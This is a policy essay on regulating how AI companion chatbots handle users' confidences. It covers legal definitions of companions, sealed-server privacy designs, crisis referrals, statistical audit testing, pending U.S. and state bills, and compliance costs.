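Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. With a rule, engineers know in advance what to build, and an inspector can check it quickly. A standard covers tricks that nobody foresaw, but a company may not know what the standard requires until a court decides.

A rule against disclosure can be checked because a message either left the company or didn't. Bans on using chats for advertising, or for training without consent, can be nearly as precise. Legislators can also define consent tightly. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would accept consent only if the company asks for it in a separate notice and makes refusing as easy as agreeing. Continued use would not count as consent, so Luka could no longer rely on it for Replika users.

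But a company barred from using chats to time its upgrade offers could still time them by the hours when Mara opens the app. So the draft on exploitation needs its open-ended words about distress and dependence as well as a list of banned uses. The draft on raising subjects is similarly mixed. Software can search replies for the word "drinking", but someone has to judge whether "look after yourself on Saturday" was a hint.

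Precise rules can also be wrong. In its proposed rules of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) asks companies for a first annual report covering all of 2027 by 1 July 2027, six months before the year ends.

### Which products the rules would cover

A law for companions must define a companion, and companies will design their products to fall outside that definition. Suppose Mara had told all this to a general assistant that she uses for work emails and has come to treat as a friend.

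A definition based on marketing would leave her out, because the company sells the product as a tool. Regulators could easily apply such a definition, but a company could escape it by marketing its companion as a "journal".

Definitions based on design are harder to escape. S. 3062, a Senate bill on children and chatbots (reproduced by Bill Sponsor), covers chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, among other things. Colorado's August draft lists signs that a chatbot is designed to simulate companionship, including a name, avatar or backstory that the user can assign, continual validation, and recall of past conversations. These signs help to decide whether certain exemptions apply. Many assistants show some of them. ChatGPT, for instance, has offered a personality called "Friendly", as Public Citizen notes. The department would weigh all the factors together, so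 the maker of Mara's assistant could not be sure beforehand whether an exemption applied.

California defines AI companions by what they can do. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes the definition as covering systems capable of sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. An assistant with a good memory could probably do that, so whether it is covered depends largely on the exemptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, many bills don't specify whether an exemption depends on a system's primary purpose. Under such a bill, it would be unclear whether Mara's assistant is exempt, since it was built for office work but talks to her every night.

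A definition based on actual use would cover her. Public Citizen cites OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But to find out which users are attached, a company has to analyse what they write, so a privacy law that used this definition would encourage more surveillance.

Public Citizen's own model law uses both marketing and design to define a social AI companion, as a system "specifically designed, marketed, or optimized" to form continuing bonds with users, even if it also performs tasks. Adding "optimized" is useful because a regulator could examine what the company rewarded when it trained and tested the model, without reading anyone's chats.

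Most of the drafts in the table avoid the problem because they don't depend on a definition of a companion. The limits on disclosure and use apply to any open-ended chatbot that stores what people write, much as the People-First Chatbot Act covers nearly every chatbot without a narrow purpose. These limits would also protect questions about spreadsheets, but few users want those sold either. The draft on raising subjects applies once a user makes a request, whatever the product is called. Only the duty to explain the terms before inviting personal conversation needs a definition of a companion, and Mara's assistant might fall outside it.

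### A promise not to look and a system that cannot

Suppose the provider promises that no employee will read Mara's messages. An auditor can read the policy, interview staff and inspect the access logs, but the company could change its policy next month. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* contrasts this promise-based privacy with constraint-based privacy, in which technical and organisational limits restrict what the company can do.

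Christakis's Sealed Mode, the separate option for health and wellbeing, uses both. The interface explains what the company keeps, for how long and who can see it, and the chatbot redirects questions on other subjects. The company stores the conversation separately, encrypts it and deletes it quickly. If the user agrees, the chatbot keeps a small health profile that lists, for example, medicines and allergies. The user can view or delete this profile, and the ordinary chatbot never uses it. Staff cannot sample conversations to check quality. They get temporary access only when a conversation meets set criteria, and each access leaves a record that they cannot alter and that independent reviewers can check.

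Most of this still relies on the company to run its own controls honestly. For the most sensitive conversations, Christakis also wants hardware that prevents the company from accessing them, and cites Apple and Meta as evidence that this works for very large numbers of users.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A request goes through four steps:

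1. The phone checks a signed statement of exactly which software each available server is running. It refuses any server whose software is missing from a public log.
2. It encrypts the request so that only the servers it has approved can open it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. An approved server decrypts the request and runs the model. Apple's administrators have no way to log in and watch.
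4. The server encrypts the reply, sends it back and deletes the request.

Outside researchers can inspect the software listed in the log, so they can test Apple's claims about it.

Meta's Private Processing, launched in 2025, lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread ones. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs the genuine app without revealing whose phone it is. It then connects to the server through an outside relay, requests a signed statement of what software the server runs, and checks this against a third party's record. If they match, the phone encrypts the messages with a key that Meta's ordinary servers don't have and sends them. The model runs in a sealed part of the server, whose memory the AMD processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. The sealed part returns the answer to the phone and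 keeps no messages.

Neither system keeps the request, but Mara wants a companion that remembers. Her phone could keep the memory notes and send the relevant ones with each message, or the company could store them encrypted with a key kept only on her devices. Either way, if she lost both her devices and her recovery key, she would lose the companion's memory, the loss some users fear most.

This design would give strong proof that the company obeys the disclosure rule. Staff could not browse Mara's chats, and a hacker or a court would get unreadable text from the company. The proof that it obeys the exploitation rule is weaker. A program inside the sealed server could detect that she was drinking and use that to choose an upgrade offer without any employee learning why, so somebody has to check both what the published software does and whether the server is running it.

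Other gaps remain. The app on Mara's phone shows her messages in readable form and could send a copy elsewhere. The company may still see from her account when she subscribes or opens the app. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from processors of this kind, and the company has physical access to its own servers. An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand the messages from Mara herself. Even perfect sealing would not stop the companion from asking her whether she has had a drink today.

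### Crisis messages in a sealed system

A sealed server can still add a crisis line's number to the reply when Mara writes that she does not want to live. It can also report how many referrals it made, which should be enough for the annual count Oregon requires.

Colorado's August draft calls for more, including the share of referrals that responded to a genuine risk. To measure that, a company would normally have people or another program examine real messages. It could run a second program inside the sealed server, but the two programs might make the same mistakes. It could also test invented conversations, but these wouldn't show how accurate its referrals were for real users.

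Contacting Mara's sister creates a harder conflict, because a person should first check for a false alarm. Christakis accepts automated checks for imminent self-harm and rare, documented escalation to staff. In a sealed system, the software could release the last few messages to a reviewer once the estimated risk passed a threshold, and notify Mara that it had done so. The company could then read her messages only when the software released them. Her privacy would depend on the threshold, so any change to it should be visible in the published software.

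Mara could instead agree in advance that her phone will alert her sister with no reviewer involved. No stranger would read her messages, but her sister would get more false alarms. An adult could reasonably choose either arrangement, or neither.

### Testing whether the companion keeps quiet

An auditor can test the rule on raising subjects without reading any real user's chats. The auditor opens accounts for invented users. Each one tells the companion a secret and asks it not to bring the subject up. Over several weeks, software plays these users in conversations that come close to the subject. For example, a user with a drinking problem might mention a party, a headache or a bad night's sleep. The Reconsider scenarios could supply some of the scripts. Another program flags replies that may mention the subject, and people check those and a sample of the others.

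The auditor also needs control accounts with no mention of the secret. A companion might recommend sparkling water to anyone, so the recommendation is suspicious only if users who mentioned drinking get it more often.

Suppose the companion keeps quiet in all 300 test conversations. If it failed with probability *p* each time, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble real use. If Mara's conversations came near the subject of her drinking twice a week, a companion with a 1% failure rate would still fail about once a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean conversations, which software can generate fairly cheaply. No number of tests can show that the companion will never fail, so a workable rule would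 set a maximum failure rate and require faster correction once a user complains.

The tests should run long enough for the user's request to drop out of the recent chat, because that is when the software is likely to lose it. Some invented users should raise the drinking themselves, or a companion could pass by refusing to discuss alcohol. The company mustn't be able to recognise the test accounts and treat them better.

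Matched test accounts can help detect exploitation. If two invented users differ only in that one has confided a drinking problem, and that user repeatedly gets more upgrade offers, the company should explain why.

Regulators are moving towards this kind of testing for children. In deciding whether a company took reasonable measures, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether the company had tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios, including ones that check whether the chatbot encourages a minor to keep their conversations secret. It would also consider whether the safeguards still worked after updates. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, a 2026 bill, describes annual independent audits of companion operators. Auditors who already had test accounts could add Mara's request to their tests at little extra cost.

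### Why negotiation and repair are harder

A company can prove that it showed Mara its terms and saved her answer, but not that she understood them or could realistically refuse. An auditor could ask a sample of users a week later what they had agreed to, which would at least expose terms that nobody understands. The People-First Chatbot Act addresses refusal by forbidding companies to deny service, charge more or offer a worse product to users who won't allow training on their chats. That would make it easier for Mara to refuse one important term, but it wouldn't let her propose her own terms.

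The terms may also be unclear. Mara asked the companion *never* to raise the drinking, but she may not have meant this to apply even if she seemed to be in danger. A friend might ask her about that at a suitable moment. A rule can require the software to confirm what she meant, but it can hardly specify the right moment. If the regulator counted confirmations, companies would probably have the software ask for a great many, and Mara would have to approve a form before an ordinary conversation.

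Parts of repair are easy to check. An auditor can confirm whether the company told Mara about the fault within 72 hours, and can repeat the test that exposed it. But if the law requires an apology, Mara learns from it only that the company is obeying the law. A regulator also can't measure repair by whether she keeps using the companion, because that would reward companies for making it hard to leave.

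The draft therefore requires steps that might make repair possible, such as a full account and a chance to set new terms. It could also entitle her to talk to an employee with the authority to correct the fault. The People-First Chatbot Act would give people who reach a customer-service chatbot a right to a human operator in the United States, but that right probably wouldn't cover someone whose AI companion had upset her.

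### What legislators have proposed

None of the model laws, bills and proposed rules considered here imposes a general duty of confidentiality on chatbot companies. Some contain parts of such a duty, and Public Citizen's model law comes close to imposing a duty of loyalty.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on 9 July 2026. The privacy group EPIC helped write the model bill behind it with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay (EPIC, 2026). Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that they reused language from existing laws and bills where possible and drafted the text to survive constitutional challenges. Legislators have also introduced a version in Vermont, according to EPIC.

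The federal bill would enforce much of the duty not to exploit a secret. It would ban companies from using chats to choose or tailor advertisements, and from training on adults' chats without consent. It would also ban selling chats, though not all other ways of sharing them, and limit storage to five years in most cases. Government bodies could demand chats only with the kind of court order they need for a wiretap. People injured by a violation of the privacy provisions could sue for up to $10,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater, and a court could increase the award if the company acted knowingly.

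Yet the same bill forbids companies to claim that a user's chats are confidential. This ban makes sense while an opponent in a lawsuit can still obtain the chats, and it would stop the most misleading advertisements. But it may not stop the character from telling Mara that her secret is safe, because it doesn't mention a chatbot's output, which the bill's ban on posing as a licensed professional expressly covers. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

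Public Citizen's model law would let companies collect and store only information that does not conflict with "a trusting party's best interests". This is the wording of a duty of loyalty, but the model law doesn't define "trusting party", and the clause doesn't mention using or disclosing information. The clause could forbid a company to store a note about Mara's drinking in order to sell her things. It might also forbid storing the note at all if a regulator decided that forgetting was better for her, even though she wants a companion that remembers. The state could recover the company's unjust gains, which is the remedy fiduciary law offers for disloyalty. But the model law mainly protects children, and only minors or their parents could sue.

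Colorado's proposed rules contain no general duty of either kind. The closest provision requires companies to turn off memory and training by default for minors. The underlying Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to follow the pattern of the other state companion laws, based on the summary in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department revised the draft rules on 6 October, so some details may have changed.

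Gluck and Fryc count about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Their tracker has categories for limits on training, advertising, and collecting or sharing data, but none for confidentiality or loyalty. One of the bills may still contain such a duty, but legislators evidently haven't proposed one often enough for the tracker to list it separately. California's newest law also puts limits on advertising and data, but only for companions available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Because Mara is an adult, China's default ban on disclosure would protect her more than any of these children's rules.

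### What the rules would cost

Public Citizen cites an estimate by the research firm Appfigures that at least 337 companion apps were earning money worldwide in 2025 and were expected to bring in a total of just over $120 million that year. That averages about $360,000 each, but most probably earn much less, because a few popular apps tend to take most of the money. A yearly audit and specialised servers could put a small company out of business and leave the market to companies like Meta that already have the hardware.

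It would be better to make compliance cheaper to prove than to exempt small providers from the duties, because even a tiny company can leak millions of intimate messages. A regulator could publish the test conversations and a simple program for running them, and require a full independent audit only for companies above a certain size. Colorado's August draft already sorts companies into five tiers by monthly users for annual reporting.

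Companies also need time to rebuild their software. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado should allow at least twelve months after it publishes the final rules, and should estimate what the rules will cost. Most of the submission concerns automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, but the complaint about timing applies to chatbots too. Colorado's attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that the offer isn't binding and that a small company can hardly rely on it when planning.

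Free services would lose some income. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users were paying for it when Christakis wrote, and OpenAI had lost nearly $8 billion in 2025. A company that can't use what people confide to choose advertisements may earn less from each free user. The People-First Chatbot Act would also stop it from offering a discount in return for training data. Some people who can't pay might then lose a companion they value.

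The rules could also make a companion seem safer than it is. If Mara saw an "independently audited" badge, she might tell the companion things she would otherwise have kept to herself. But the auditor would have checked only who could read her messages, not whether the companion gives good advice or makes her more dependent on it. Christakis considers three ways to oversee a sealed mode. Companies could declare that they comply, which is quick but hard to verify. They could follow a technical standard, which takes time to write and may soon be out of date. Or they could seek a regulator's certificate, which is the most credible option but may not keep pace with the product.

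Whichever option a legislature chose, the label should say what the auditor tested and what risks remain. For a sealed companion, it might read, "Our staff cannot read your chats, but a court can still order you to hand them over." Few companies would volunteer the warning about courts, so the rule would have to require it.
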